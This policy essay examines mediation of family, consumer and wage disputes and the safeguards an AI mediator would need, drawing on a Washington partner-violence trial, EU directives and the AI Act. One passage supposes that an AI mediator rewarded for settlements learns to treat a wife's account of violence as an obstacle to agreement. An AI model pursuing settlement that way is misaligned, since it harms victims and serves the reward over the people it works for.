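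A new interpretation of the family law took effect in February 2025. Cao's *Top court clarifies protection of children involved in family disputes* (2025) explains that the interpretation directs courts to issue protection orders promptly for children involved in a divorce who meet the conditions. Chambers' *Family Law 2026*, a guide for lawyers, adds that courts now work with the police, shelters and counsellors in cases of violence.

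These changes could help women whose cases used to fail because a judge did not regard what had happened to them as violence. But the judges in Michelson's samples already had a clear instruction not to deny a divorce to a victim, and they seldom followed it. New rules may have little effect if courts still reward judges for closing cases quietly. Michelson's figures stop around 2016 and the Lis' hearing took place in 2011, so neither shows how judges behave today. *剥洋葱people｜锁不住的门* (2026), a report published by China Digital Times, describes one recent case, that of a 40-year-old woman whose husband first beat her in 2012. For more than ten years she called the police and asked others for help, but people kept urging her to reconcile.

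### AI and the missing record

Some Chinese courts already use AI alongside mediation. China Daily's *Guangxi's courts bank on mediation* (2026) credits AI with helping courts in that region resolve international commercial disputes faster. Speed is a more reasonable goal in those disputes, where companies can usually hire lawyers, than in a divorce where one spouse may be afraid of the other and may have to go home with them afterwards.

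A developer might train an AI divorce mediator on past cases, but the Chinese records often omit violence. If judges drop it from the discussion, the mediated agreements are unlikely to mention it. The judgments are only slightly better, since most of the judges' reasons ignore violence even when the wife has described it in detail. A model trained on these documents could learn to treat violence as rare in divorces and irrelevant to who gets the flat or the children. Rewarding the model for settlements would make this worse, because it would learn to treat a wife's account of a beating as an obstacle to agreement.

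Removing the reward would not restore the missing information, so the developer would also need the wives' original petitions. The system would have to ask each spouse privately about violence before proposing any terms. If a wife reported violence, the system would need to keep her answer from her husband until she was safe, and a person would have to decide whether mediation should go ahead.

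## A Washington trial of mediation where partner violence was reported

The superior court in Washington, DC, refers most separating families to its own mediation office, but the office used to send couples with a history of serious partner violence back to a judge. *New Services for Families in the DC Superior Court* (Applegate, Adams and colleagues, 2019) describes how the office's staff began to question whether victims of violence were really unable to negotiate, and whether mediation was more dangerous for them than court.

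*Intimate Partner Violence (IPV) and Family Dispute Resolution* (Holtzworth-Munroe, Beck and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomized trial that tested whether mediation could be safe for parents who reported high levels of partner violence. The researchers sent 67 cases back to court, 64 to shuttle mediation and 65 to mediation by video. They knew of no earlier study that had tested this.

### Who could take part

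Before any mediation, a specialist on the office's staff interviewed each parent alone. The interview included a questionnaire called the Mediator's Assessment of Safety Issues and Concerns, which lists specific acts of psychological abuse, coercive control, physical and sexual violence, and stalking. For each act, the specialist asked whether the other parent had ever done it and whether it had happened in the past year. Other questions covered injuries and fear. *Intimate Partner Violence and Custody Decisions* (Holtzworth-Munroe and Beck, 2021) cites evidence that this questionnaire detects more violence than other screening methods.

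A case was eligible if the specialist thought that the violence either parent reported ruled out ordinary joint mediation. The researchers set no cut-off score because they had no data to base one on and the specialists wanted to use their own judgement. The specialists paid particular attention to weapons, injuries, escalating violence and fear of the other parent.

The trial excluded families that needed emergency intervention or had an open child abuse case. It also excluded parents who were in jail, faced criminal charges that would interfere with mediation, or were too ill to take part, for example with acute psychosis. Parents had to be comfortable speaking English, since most mediators spoke no other language. If there was a protection order, both parents and a judge had to agree to change it temporarily so that the parents could attend.

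A researcher then asked each parent separately for consent, and both agreed in 58.6% of the eligible cases. The parents knew they had a two-thirds chance of being in a mediation group, so the results describe people who were willing to try mediation.

### Keeping the parents apart

Parents arrived and left at different times, and staff escorted them to separate secured suites. Each parent could bring a support person. The building had guards and a metal detector, and every mediation room had a button to call for help.

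In the shuttle sessions, the mediator carried every message between the parents and could not bring them together, although some parents said they would have preferred to meet. In video mediation, the mediator and each parent sat in separate rooms of the same building and saw each other on screens. Shack (2021) explains in *For Family Cases Involving Reports of Intimate Partner Violence* that the mediator took regular breaks to ask whether each parent was comfortable continuing, and could switch to audio or to separate conversations. Either parent could turn off the video in their room at any time.

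The mediators were experienced, but mostly in joint mediation. To prepare them, the researchers gave them two extra days of training and a manual that explained the dynamics of partner violence and how to run each procedure (Applegate, Beck and colleagues, 2021, *Preparing Mediators to Mediate Cases Reporting High IPV*). In monthly phone calls, the mediators discussed cases and checked that they were still following the manual.

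Mediators discussed custody, time with the children, child support and the divorce, but did not try to establish whether the violence had happened. Violence also disappeared from settlement talks in Chinese courts, but the Washington staff had already asked about it in private and used the answers to choose a safer procedure. The parents also had to return to court to have any agreement approved.

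### Safety, agreements and terms

*Enhancing Safety for Separating Families Affected by Domestic and Family Violence* (Krella, Painter and colleagues, 2025) reports that parents in mediation felt safer than parents in court. They averaged 6.16 on a five-question scale, compared with 5.28 in court, a gap of roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation. Parents in mediation were also more satisfied with the process, but no more satisfied with the outcome. Of those in mediation, 87% thought the process was appropriate for their case, compared with 76% in court. Court cases took three times as long to resolve as mediated ones.

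Parents reached agreement in 43% of shuttle cases and 22% of video cases. These percentages probably leave out some of the cases assigned to mediation, because Holtzworth-Munroe and Beck's record of the data lists only 49 shuttle and 50 video cases:

*(0.43 × 49) + (0.22 × 50) ≈ 32 agreements*

Jiang, Applegate and colleagues (2023), in *Parents reporting partner violence*, report that 98 cases started mediation and 68% of those ended without agreement. About 30 of the 129 cases assigned to mediation therefore seem never to have started it, while hardly any cases dropped out of the court group. If the parents who dropped out were the most frightened, the results would make mediation look safer than it was.

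The researchers also compared the documents that finally resolved the cases. Those in the mediation groups more often covered how the parents would deal with each other:

| What the final document included | Mediation groups | Court group |
|---|---|---|
| Any terms on communication between the parents | 56% | 31% |
| Limits on arguing in front of the children | 44% | 14% |
| Hopes for better communication, such as civil discussions | 38% | 8% |
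| Limits on passing messages through a child | 35% | 10% |

Some of these terms might reduce the risk of violence, though a promise to try to be civil is hard to enforce. There were no significant differences in custody or parenting time, and few in safety provisions such as supervised handovers of the children. This is some evidence that violent parents do not get much better terms in mediation, but a trial of this size could easily miss a moderate difference.

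Similar terms also don't show that either group's terms were right. The researchers recorded what the documents contained but didn't assess what a court should have ordered on the true facts. If judges overlook violence, a mediated agreement could match a typical court order and still leave a child unsafe. Belga News Agency's *Report warns Belgian judges often downplay violence against women in civil court* describes courts that granted visits or joint custody even when violence had been established. A better test would have independent family lawyers review the evidence and write the order they thought the law required, then compare that order with the actual terms.

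### One year later

After a year, the difference in satisfaction had disappeared. *Intimate Partner Violence and Family Dispute Resolution* (Holtzworth-Munroe, Applegate and colleagues, 2021) found no significant differences between mediation and court in continuing violence, conflict between the parents, how the children were doing, or returns to court. Parents who had gone to court reported more social support. Those who had mediated by video reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than those in shuttle mediation.

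Seeing a violent former partner on a screen might explain the last result, but with so many measures, the result could also be due to chance. Mediators also preferred the shuttle procedure, judging it appropriate in 90% of cases, compared with 78% for video. Krella and colleagues' follow-up figures add up to 179 people, roughly half of the parents. Those who were still being harassed may have been harder to reach.

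In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, parents who tried mediation without reaching agreement reported more harassment and less social support at follow-up than one or both of the other groups. This isn't evidence that mediators should push harder for agreement, because nobody assigned parents to agree or disagree, and a parent whose former partner is less hostile will probably find it easier to settle. Jiang and colleagues suggest that parents who don't reach agreement may need additional services.

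The trial can't show that ordinary mediation would be as safe, because none of these parents mediated in the same room and few mediation offices have this much security. *Analysis of Mediation Agreements of Families* studied an ordinary programme, where only 5% of couples who reported abuse were screened out of mediation. Only 6.5% of the agreements between such couples included supervised parenting time or restrictions on contact, and the terms of the agreements were unrelated to the overall level of abuse.

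### The European ban on compulsory mediation

Article 48 of the Istanbul Convention, a European treaty adopted in 2011, requires member states to prohibit "mandatory alternative dispute resolution processes, including mediation and conciliation" for all the forms of violence that the treaty covers (Council of Europe, 2024). The treaty's explanatory report, quoted in *Mandatory Family Mediation Schemes in the Context of the Istanbul Convention* (Radanova and Kasiulaite, 2025), gives the reason that victims can never enter such a process "on a level equal to that of the perpetrator". According to the report, domestic violence should also not become a private matter again, and the state should provide a hearing before a neutral judge.

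The ban is compatible with the Washington results because it applies to compulsory mediation, and everyone in the trial had volunteered. Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues stress that their findings don't support requiring anyone with a history of partner violence to mediate. In about 41% of eligible cases, at least one parent did not consent. The trial offers no evidence about how these parents would have fared if they had been forced to mediate.

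The reasoning behind the ban, that victims can never negotiate as equals, also counts against voluntary mediation, which the ban doesn't cover. The trial gives some reason to doubt that claim, but a mother can feel safe in a separate room and still give way because she fears what her former husband will do next week. The parents may be just as unequal in court, but a judge can protect her without his agreement.

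Article 48 also works only if someone notices the violence. Radanova and Kasiulaite report that 20 of the 27 EU countries have some form of compulsory family mediation. Lithuania lets victims opt out, but some don't think of themselves as victims, and others, especially those without a lawyer, don't know they can refuse. The EU has no common method of screening for violence. A private interview with every parent, as in Washington, would make the ban more effective.

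### Which safeguards software could carry out

An AI mediator could conduct much of the private intake, asking every parent the same detailed questions, including in languages that the Washington mediators didn't speak. But the Washington staff knew that each parent was alone in the room. When a parent answers from home, nobody can be sure of that, and a violent partner may be reading the messages. Krella and colleagues describe women who put up with electronic surveillance because they feared that resisting would make things worse. An AI intake may therefore be safest in a private room at a court or advice centre, on a device that the other parent has never touched.

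Interpreting the answers is harder to automate. A program can flag a weapon or a recent injury, but the researchers had no evidence for a safe cut-off score, so a developer who set one would be guessing. A more cautious design would refer any report of violence or fear to a trained person, even if this meant many unnecessary referrals.

A text-based system can easily keep the parents apart by talking to each of them separately. Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues suggest testing a similar arrangement over video, in which each parent sees only the mediator. But separation doesn't stop every threat. If a father writes that he hopes his daughter still likes the lake, only her mother may know that he once threatened to drown her there. An AI that passes on the message delivers the threat, and a human shuttle mediator might do the same. It would be safer for either mediator to pass on only the proposed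 terms.

Software is also well suited to slowing mediation down. Some parents in Washington liked shuttle mediation because it gave them time to think without interruption, and an AI could give them more time by waiting a day or a week for a reply. It could also prevent anyone from accepting an offer on the day it arrives. But abusive parents sometimes drag out court proceedings to keep control or run up the other side's costs, so a person would need to be able to end a pause as well as allow one.

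A person needs to judge whether a parent is afraid, even though people often miss fear. GPT-4.1's ratings of fear in the refund experiment hardly matched people's ratings, although newer models may do better. But a frightened parent may write short, polite messages and agree to everything, and a system designed to detect anger or deadlock would classify that as progress. A trained person who has read the intake could call the parent and ask what is going on.

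An AI can close a chat as soon as someone presses a button. If nobody presses it, someone has to decide whether a parent is too frightened to continue, and what to tell the other parent. Telling a man that his former wife has raised a safety concern could put her in danger. In Washington, guards were already in the building if help was needed, but an AI might not know where a parent is, or whether a police car outside her house would protect her or provoke an attack. A person on duty would need to know each parent's location and have agreed with them in advance what to do.

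### A Canadian proposal for compulsory AI mediation

In August 2026 CBA National Magazine published Jason Ward's *The case for court-hosted AI family mediation in Canada*, which proposes a more ambitious use of AI. Canada's civil courts had more than 278,500 active family cases in the previous year, and by some counts as many as 80% of the people in them had no lawyer. Ward wants legislation to make AI mediation a free step in every family case. A judge would decide when it applies, and urgent matters would go straight to court.

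Each spouse would complete a sworn intake alone, including safety screening. The system would then state the law on each open question and the outcome a court could realistically reach, giving both spouses the same figure. It would draw on a closed collection of checked legal sources, suggest options and draft the agreement, while a human supervisor watched for problems. If the spouses didn't settle, a judge would receive a record of what they had agreed on and what remained unresolved.

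Giving both spouses the same legal forecast would help people who don't know what they are owed, which was probably true of many claimants in Albuquerque. Ward also acknowledges that experienced professionals miss coercive control and that no checklist reliably catches it. If a party signaled a safety concern by any route, the mediation would stop, and that person would decide whether to continue.

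This rule protects people who speak up. In Washington, both parents had to agree privately before entering mediation, but under Ward's plan a frightened spouse who says nothing would be in mediation by default, which is also the weakness of the opt-outs in Europe. The sworn intake could make this worse. If a wife denies the violence because her husband is in the next room, then describes it a month later, she would be contradicting her own sworn statement, and his lawyer could use this against her.

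The supervisor may also have too much to do. The Washington office used an intake specialist, a mediator, escorts and guards for each case. Ward expects the court time saved to pay for the service, but the proposal doesn't specify how many sessions one supervisor would watch or who would help a spouse after the mediation stops. AFCC Ontario's *Let People Lead and Let AI Assist* describes a smaller role for AI in family mediation, with tasks such as intake, scheduling and first drafts.

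Ward suggests that British Columbia could begin a pilot without new legislation. The pilot could leave out the compulsory step and ask each spouse privately whether they want to take part. It could randomly assign consenting couples with no sign of violence to an AI or a human mediator, then compare the terms they reach with what independent family lawyers think a court should order. Couples who report violence could go to a human shuttle mediator, with the AI helping only with paperwork and legal information.

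## European consumer rules that limit what a settlement can take away

The safeguards in the Washington trial and in Ward's proposal mainly protect people's safety and their freedom to refuse. Legislators can also protect what people are owed by making a right mandatory, so that nobody can validly give it up by agreement. For example, if customers have a mandatory right to a refund for faulty goods, a shop can't remove it by printing "no refunds" on the receipt. But if a customer and a shop later settle a dispute about that refund, the procedure they use determines how much of the right the customer keeps.

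The European Union's *Directive 2013/11/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) sets minimum standards for handling consumers' complaints against traders out of court. Member states must write them into national law. The standards apply to officially listed bodies, which may bring the two sides together, propose a solution or impose one. A body normally has 90 days from receiving the complete file to produce an outcome, and can charge the consumer no more than a nominal fee. The American AI Arbitrator, by comparison, costs the claimant $2,500.

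### One faulty laptop, two procedures

Suppose a buyer pays €800 for a laptop and the screen fails after three months. The shop repairs it, the screen fails again, and the shop blames a spilled drink. Suppose also that the law gives buyers a mandatory right to a full refund when a repair doesn't fix a fault.

In the first procedure, the body proposes that the shop pay €500. Under Article 9 of the directive, the body must tell the buyer before they accept that they are free to refuse, that they can still go to court, and that a court applying the law might reach a different result. It must also explain the legal effect of accepting and allow a reasonable time to think. If the buyer accepts the €500, they may have given up €300 they were legally entitled to, and Article 9 doesn't prevent this.

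In the second procedure, the body imposes a solution. Under Article 10, its decision binds the buyer only if they knew in advance that it would be binding and specifically accepted this. Under Article 11, the decision can't deprive the buyer of protection that a contract could not have removed, so if the body finds that the laptop was faulty, it can't award €500 as a fair middle figure.

| | The body proposes €500 | The body imposes €500 |
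|---|---|---|
| Can the buyer refuse the result? | Yes | No, if they agreed in advance to be bound |
| What must the body tell the buyer? | That they can refuse or go to court, and that a court might decide differently | That the decision will be binding |
| Can a buyer with a faulty laptop lawfully end up with €500? | Yes, by accepting it | No |

The difference makes sense if being able to refuse is enough for buyers to protect their interests. But a buyer who needs a working laptop by Monday may accept €500 even after reading every warning.

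The warnings can also be very general. The directive's preamble recommends that bodies inform consumers of their rights before they accept a proposal, but Article 9 requires bodies only to say that a court might decide differently. This warning is accurate whether the buyer would probably win the full €800 or nothing. The jeweller in Albuquerque who settled for no money would have learned from it that a judge might award something, but not how much. A norm-educating mediator, in Waldman's terms, would tell the laptop buyer about the right to a full refund, which Article 9 allows but does not require.

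Article 11 doesn't protect the buyer from errors of fact. If the body wrongly believes the story about the spilled drink, it can award nothing, because a buyer who broke the screen has no right to a refund. The article also covers only mandatory protection, which can be less than the buyer's full entitlement. If the shop had promised to lend customers a laptop during repairs, and no law required this, Article 11 wouldn't protect the buyer's contractual claim to one.

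The article also applies to cross-border purchases. If a German shop sells to customers in Portugal under contracts governed by German law, a body that imposes a solution still can't take away the buyers' mandatory protection under Portuguese law.

### Incentives and gaps in coverage

Some of the directive's other rules address problems that came up with AI mediators. Each body must publish the kinds of rules it uses to resolve disputes, such as law, general fairness or an industry code, which is close to the stated aim that an AI mediator needs. The pay of the people in charge must not depend on the outcome, so the rule would forbid the bonus that human mediators in the refund experiment earned only if the parties agreed. Because the rule applies to people, it may not cover a software company that charges the body a fee for each settlement, or a model whose developers rewarded it for reaching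 agreements during training.

Bodies also have to report what share of cases ended early and, if they know, how often the parties complied. If a member state allows bodies in which the people in charge are employed or paid only by the individual trader, those bodies must also report what share of their solutions favoured the consumer and what share favoured the trader. These figures could reveal a body that nearly always sides with the trader who pays for it. They can't show whether consumers got what they were owed, since a €500 payment might count as favouring the laptop buyer even if the buyer was owed more.

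The directive doesn't apply to a trader's own complaints system or to direct negotiations. A shop could therefore put an AI "mediator" on its website without giving the Article 9 warnings, although other consumer laws would still apply. The directive also excludes claims that traders bring against consumers, such as most debt collection. In Albuquerque, those were the cases in which repeat players did well, and the people they sued would probably have benefited from a warning and a few days to think.

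### The 2025 revision and automated procedures

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) amends the earlier directive but leaves Articles 9 and 11 unchanged. Under a new rule, bodies that use automated means in their decision-making must tell the parties in advance, in clear language, and let them ask for a qualified person from the body to review the outcome. Member states must adopt the necessary laws by 20 March 2028 and apply them from 20 September 2028.

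According to the preamble, decision-making includes anything that influences whether the body takes a case or how the case ends, but not purely administrative tasks. An AI that works out the €500 proposal would probably count, while one that only translates the shop's letters would not. A chatbot that carries messages and suggests trades is harder to classify, because the parties decide the outcome themselves.

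The new rule also leaves the timing of the review open. If the buyer accepts the AI's proposal and later discovers that it ignored the failed repair, they can ask a person to review the outcome. But the directive doesn't specify whether the reviewer can undo an agreement that both sides have accepted. A careful body would offer the review while the buyer is still considering the proposal.

The revision also extends the rules to more disputes, including those over misleading advertising that led to a purchase and over digital services that people get in exchange for personal data. Traders outside the EU can take part if they agree to. EU traders must normally tell the body within 20 working days whether they will participate, and they can refuse unless national law or a contract obliges them to take part. If they don't answer, the body may treat this as a refusal and close the case, and the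 buyer would then have to go to court or give up.

### When the AI Act treats dispute resolution as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, a separate law, puts its strictest requirements for permitted systems on those it classifies as high-risk. Under point 8(a) of Annex III, these include AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and AI "used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". Recital 61, part of the act's preamble, limits the dispute resolution category to proceedings whose outcomes "produce legal effects for the parties". It adds that people must make the final decisions.

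The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, suggest how to apply these words. Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that under the draft, arbitration usually qualifies because an award is legally enforceable, while mediation typically doesn't because its outcome isn't binding in itself. A system can be high-risk even if it only assists with either interpreting the facts and law or applying the law to the facts.

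In its examples from courts, the European Commission classes a system that drafts decisions in small claims as high-risk, even if a judge reviews the drafts, but not one that transcribes hearings or arranges events from the evidence in a timeline. If a system does several things, the Commission looks at their combined effect on the decision.

By this test, a system like the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator would be high-risk if a European arbitration body used it, because it analyses legal issues and drafts the award. Producing a timeline would not be enough on its own. According to Wolters Kluwer, the draft guidelines don't resolve whether the act covers an arbitration in the United States when one party is in Europe or the winner later enforces the award there.

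### Which AI mediators probably fall outside

Most of the AI mediators described so far would probably not be high-risk under the draft guidelines. LLMediator reworded messages and helped people negotiate, and the GPT-5 mediator in the refund experiment proposed terms that the buyer and seller could refuse. The Habermas Machine drafts statements on public questions and doesn't resolve disputes about legal claims. A forecasting tool that one party uses to prepare, such as the arbitration association's Resolution Simulator, would also fall outside the high-risk category. According to the law firm Aceris Law, the draft's test includes intended use by a dispute resolution body, and the parties and their lawyers are not such a body.

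Mediation is less distinct from arbitration than it seems. A mediator's proposal binds no one at first, but it usually becomes a contract once both sides sign it, and a court can sometimes make it enforceable like a judgment. The draft guidelines leave legal effects to national law, so an AI that proposes solutions for an ombudsman could be high-risk in a country where the trader is bound as soon as the consumer accepts.

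Court-hosted mediation is another difficult case. Under Ward's Canadian proposal, a judge would receive a record of the mediation if the spouses didn't settle. If a European court used this design, a record that only listed the open issues might count as administrative help, but one that also included the AI's analysis of the law would probably mean the system was assisting the judge.

This could discourage developers from including legal information. A system that only passes on offers is clearly less regulated than one that explains the right to a refund and applies it to the laptop. A developer could simplify compliance by removing the explanation to stay out of the high-risk category, but the mediator would then be worse for a buyer who doesn't know the law.

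Wolters Kluwer says a high-risk system must meet several requirements before it reaches the market, including risk management, testing, technical documentation, traceability, human oversight and a conformity assessment (a formal check that the system complies). Testing could reveal that a system undervalues claims written in poor German, and good records could help a reviewer find out why it suggested €500. These duties concern how developers build the system and how people supervise it, so they don't guarantee that any particular buyer gets the correct refund.

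They also don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. One reason was that the technical standards for showing compliance were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had published only one of these standards, on quality management, by then.

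An AI mediator outside the high-risk category may still have to make clear that it is an AI. Piñeiro (2026), in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*, reports that the act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Until the new consumer rule takes effect in 2028, a buyer could therefore know that an AI proposed the €500 but have no right under the EU consumer directive to ask a person to review it.

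### Self-determination in American mediation

In the United States, the best-known ethical code for mediators, the Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, relies on the parties' choice. The American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution revised it in 2005. Its first standard is self-determination, meaning that each party makes a voluntary, free and informed decision about both the process and the outcome. Mediators must not undermine this to raise their settlement rate or because a court pressures them, and they can't accept a fee that depends on the result.

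Chinese courts that required judges to mediate a certain percentage of cases would have trouble meeting these standards, and so would a developer who rewarded an AI for every agreement. But the standards don't set minimum terms for a settlement. They state that a mediator can't personally ensure that a choice is informed, and that mediators should, where appropriate, tell the parties they may want to consult other professionals. A worker who can't afford a lawyer may be unable to follow this advice. The standards are a professional code, so they have legal force only where a court or another authority adopts them.

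### Court approval of wage settlements

Under American wage law, the parties' consent isn't always enough to settle a claim. In *Lynn's Food Stores, Inc. v. United States* (Goldberg, 1982), a grocery business asked a federal court to approve settlements with its employees, whom the Department of Labor had calculated were owed more than $10,000 in back wages. According to Quimbee's summary of the case, after talks with the department failed, the business went directly to the employees and offered them $1,000 to share if they gave up their claims. The employees, who seemed not to know that the department had found they were owed anything, accepted.

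The appeals court refused to approve the deal. It reasoned that Congress had made the wage and hour rules mandatory because employers often have much more bargaining power than workers. If workers could sign these rights away in private, the most powerful employers could avoid the law most easily.

The decision left two ways to settle. In the first, the Department of Labor supervises the payment of back wages. An employee who accepts the money gives up the right to sue, as the same appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, confirmed in a later case. In the second, the employee sues and a judge reviews the settlement. *Cole et al v. USA Travel Centers, LLC et al* (2011), a ruling from the Middle District of Alabama, quotes the appeals court's reason for treating these settlements differently, which is that a lawsuit brought by employees provides some assurance that the two sides are really opposed.

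The judge doesn't have to insist on every dollar claimed. The test, as the Southern District of Florida puts it, is whether the deal is a "fair and reasonable resolution of a bona fide dispute". A bona fide dispute is a genuine one, for instance about how many hours someone worked. Suppose a worker claims $1,500 in unpaid wages. The employer admits owing $900 and disputes the other $600. Vidmar's ratio, which the small-claims research used to leave out the admitted part of a debt, separates a compromise on the disputed hours from a discount on admitted wages:

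*Settlement of $1,200: (1,200 − 900) ÷ (1,500 − 900) = 0.5*

*Settlement of $700: (700 − 900) ÷ (1,500 − 900) ≈ −0.33*

The first settlement pays all the admitted wages and half of the disputed ones. The second has a negative ratio, which means that the worker has given up wages the employer admits owing. A judge would have good reason to reject it, even though it pays almost half of the total claim and so looks like an ordinary compromise. An AI mediator could check the ratio before proposing any figure, though an employer who knew this might admit less.

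Article 9 of the consumer directive would let the laptop buyer accept €500 after a warning, even if the shop admitted the fault. The wage rule in *Lynn's Food* doesn't let a warning replace the review. It treats a worker's signature as weak evidence of fairness because the worker may fear losing the job, whereas the laptop buyer can shop elsewhere next time.

American courts disagree about whether the law requires this review. Crowell & Moring's *Eleventh Circuit Reaffirms Necessity of Judicial Approval of FLSA Settlements* (2013) describes how the appeals court reaffirmed its rule that year in another unpaid overtime case, after several decisions had allowed private settlements. Jackson Lewis' *Courts Increasingly Question Obligation to Review FLSA Settlements* reports that most federal courts followed *Lynn's Food* for 40 years but that more of them now doubt it. In one case in the Western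 District of Tennessee, the parties argued that the judge didn't need to review their settlement, or should at least do so confidentially. The judge acknowledged that the appeals courts were split, then ordered the parties to submit the settlement or resume litigating.

### Whether warnings and reviews work

There is little direct evidence that any of these safeguards leads to fairer terms. The preamble to the European Union's 2025 revision cites a 2023 evaluation for findings about access. Use of the procedures had stayed fairly stable, and many people didn't know about them or found them complicated. The preamble doesn't report whether consumers who received the Article 9 warnings refused more poor offers. The *Lynn's Food* decision rests on an argument about bargaining power and the facts of one case.

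Because American courts disagree about whether a judge must approve wage settlements, researchers could compare settlements in places that require approval with those in places that don't. They could measure how much of the admitted and disputed wages workers received, how long settlement took and how many cases settled. The main difficulty is that settlements without court approval are often private, so those that most need study would be the hardest to find.

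A review may also be less thorough than it sounds. Fiss worried that nobody has much reason to point out a class settlement's flaws to the judge. The same concern applies to wage settlements if the worker needs the money and both lawyers want to finish the case. The Chinese divorce judgments also show that a judge under pressure to close cases can overlook a right that the law clearly protects.

Employers object that approval makes settlement slower and less certain. *Judicial Approval No More*, an article by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, describes their frustration that a hard-won deal both sides accept could fail at the last minute over a procedural requirement. The cost can be serious in a small case. If preparing for the review costs each side $300 in lawyers' fees, the worker and employer in the example would together spend the $600 they are arguing about. The employer may also offer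 less to make up for the expense, and a worker behind on the rent may prefer $1,100 today to $1,200 in two months.

Some settlements ought to fail, however, including the $1,000 offer in *Lynn's Food*. A lower settlement rate is a drawback only if the lost deals would have been better for the weaker party than what followed. Reviews can also benefit people outside the dispute. When a settlement goes into a public court file, other employees may learn that they have the same claim, which may be one reason employers prefer confidentiality.

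Warnings cost almost nothing, so an AI mediator can give one in every case, along with the specific rule and a period for reflection. People may click past a standard text, as they do with terms and conditions. The system could instead ask the laptop buyer to state in their own words what they would give up by accepting €500, and refer the case to a person if the answer shows that they don't know about the refund.

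Software could also make reviews cheaper by preparing a one-page file with the admitted sum, the disputed sum, the evidence for each and the proposed payment. A judge or official could then spend most of the time on settlements that pay less than the admitted sum or involve a worker without a lawyer. The reviewer would still need access to the original documents, because a system that helped to reach the settlement might leave out evidence against it, such as a payslip.

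## Weighing a settlement against an entitlement

A judge who reviews a wage settlement can insist that the employer pay whatever it admits owing. In most settlements, the worker gives up some of the disputed amount. Whether the worker gives up too much depends on what they could expect without a deal, which a mediator can estimate with simple arithmetic.

### Bargaining in the shadow of the law

The idea behind the arithmetic comes from research on divorce. Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, noted that probably fewer than 10% of American divorces involved a dispute that reached a courtroom, and that a hearing on an uncontested divorce in Connecticut took four minutes on average. The law still affected couples who settled, because the order a court would make if talks failed gave each spouse something to bargain with.

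In one of their examples, a couple has $10,000 in shares. A court would give each spouse half, but a trial would cost each of them $1,000, leaving each with $4,000. Neither should therefore settle for less than that. If the husband threatens to sue unless his wife accepts $4,500, she can work out that suing would leave him with only $4,000. She can refuse, unless he would rather punish her than have the money.

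Mnookin and Kornhauser add that she would know this "with proper legal advice". They assume that nobody agrees to a deal that leaves them worse off than going to court, but people who don't know the law can easily accept one. Mnookin and Kornhauser write that a person may need a lawyer simply to learn what their bargaining chips are.

They still wanted the law to give divorcing couples broad freedom to settle. An agreement saves money and reduces distress and delay, and the spouses know their own wishes better than a judge does. But they wanted couples to bargain under fair legal standards, and thought courts should not enforce agreements obtained through fraud or overreaching.

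### The deposit dispute in numbers

In the deposit dispute, the tenant claims $1,200 and the landlord offers nothing. Suppose the tenant has an 80% chance of winning the whole sum in court and a 20% chance of winning nothing. Going to court would cost the tenant $200, mostly in fees and lost wages. It would cost the landlord, who has done it before, $100. Neither can recover these costs from the other.

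*Expected award = 0.8 × 1,200 = $960*

*Tenant's walk-away value = 960 − 200 = $760*

*Landlord's expected loss = 960 + 100 = $1,060*

Any payment between $760 and $1,060 is better than court for both sides. The range is $300 wide because settling would save them that much in total. The midpoint, $910, gives each side half the saving. Splitting the difference between their opening positions gives $600, which is $160 less than the tenant can expect from court.

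Now suppose that waiting for a hearing would cost the tenant another $300, because they would have to pay for temporary housing until they had a deposit for the next flat:

*Tenant's walk-away value = 960 − 200 − 300 = $460*

The tenant is now better off accepting $600, although it is 37.5% below the expected award. A mediator who aims for the middle of the range would now propose $760 instead of $910 because the tenant is short of money, even though the flat, the lease and the evidence are the same.

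These figures are averages, and the tenant goes to court only once. Leaving aside the cost of delay, the tenant would end up either $1,000 better off or $200 worse off. A tenant with $100 in the bank can't afford to lose $200, and might accept less than $760 even if they were in no hurry. A landlord with a hundred such disputes would lose about 80 of them and can plan around the average.

Mnookin and Kornhauser call people risk-averse if they would accept less than the average result to avoid a gamble. Such people do worse in negotiations with someone who doesn't mind gambling, especially if the law is vague. If the law gave each parent half of a child's time, both would know what to expect from a court. If a judge instead decides by the "best interests of the child", either parent might lose custody, and the more risk-averse parent will give up more to avoid a trial. "Ordinary wear" is also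 a vague standard, though the tenant has much less to lose than a parent.

### Uncertainty, cost and need

A settlement of $600 is $600 less than the tenant claimed. The gap has three possible causes:

| Reason for accepting less | Largest discount it can explain | Share of the $600 discount, counting need last |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the result | 1,200 − 960 = $240 | $240 |
| Cost of going to court | 960 − 760 = $200 | $200 |
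| Need for money now | 760 − 460 = $300 | $160 |

Even if the mediator allows the full discount for uncertainty and cost, only the tenant's need can explain the last $160.

A mediator can usually accept the discount for uncertainty, since the landlord also gives up a 20% chance of paying nothing. But the expected award of $960 differs from the tenant's entitlement, which is $1,200 if the tenant left the flat spotless and nothing if the damage used up the deposit. The mediator can ask why the result is uncertain. Suppose the landlord has dated photographs that would raise the tenant's chance to 95%, and the expected award to $1,140. Hiding them is then worth $180 to the landlord, so the mediator should ask for them before treating the uncertainty as genuine.

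Ordinary court costs are also a fair reason to accept less, but the mediator doesn't have to propose a lower figure just because the tenant's costs are higher. A payment of $960 would still save the tenant $200 and the landlord $100. The landlord can also drive up the tenant's costs, as Fiss warned. If repeated postponements cost the tenant another $100, the midpoint falls by $50.

A landlord who ignores court orders gains in a similar way. If tenants manage to collect only three out of four awards from this landlord, the calculation becomes:

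*Tenant's walk-away value = (0.8 × 0.75 × 1,200) − 200 = $520*

The tenant might then be wise to take $600 in cash, even if they don't need the money urgently. But a mediator who proposed $600 for this reason would be rewarding the landlord for not paying what courts had ordered.

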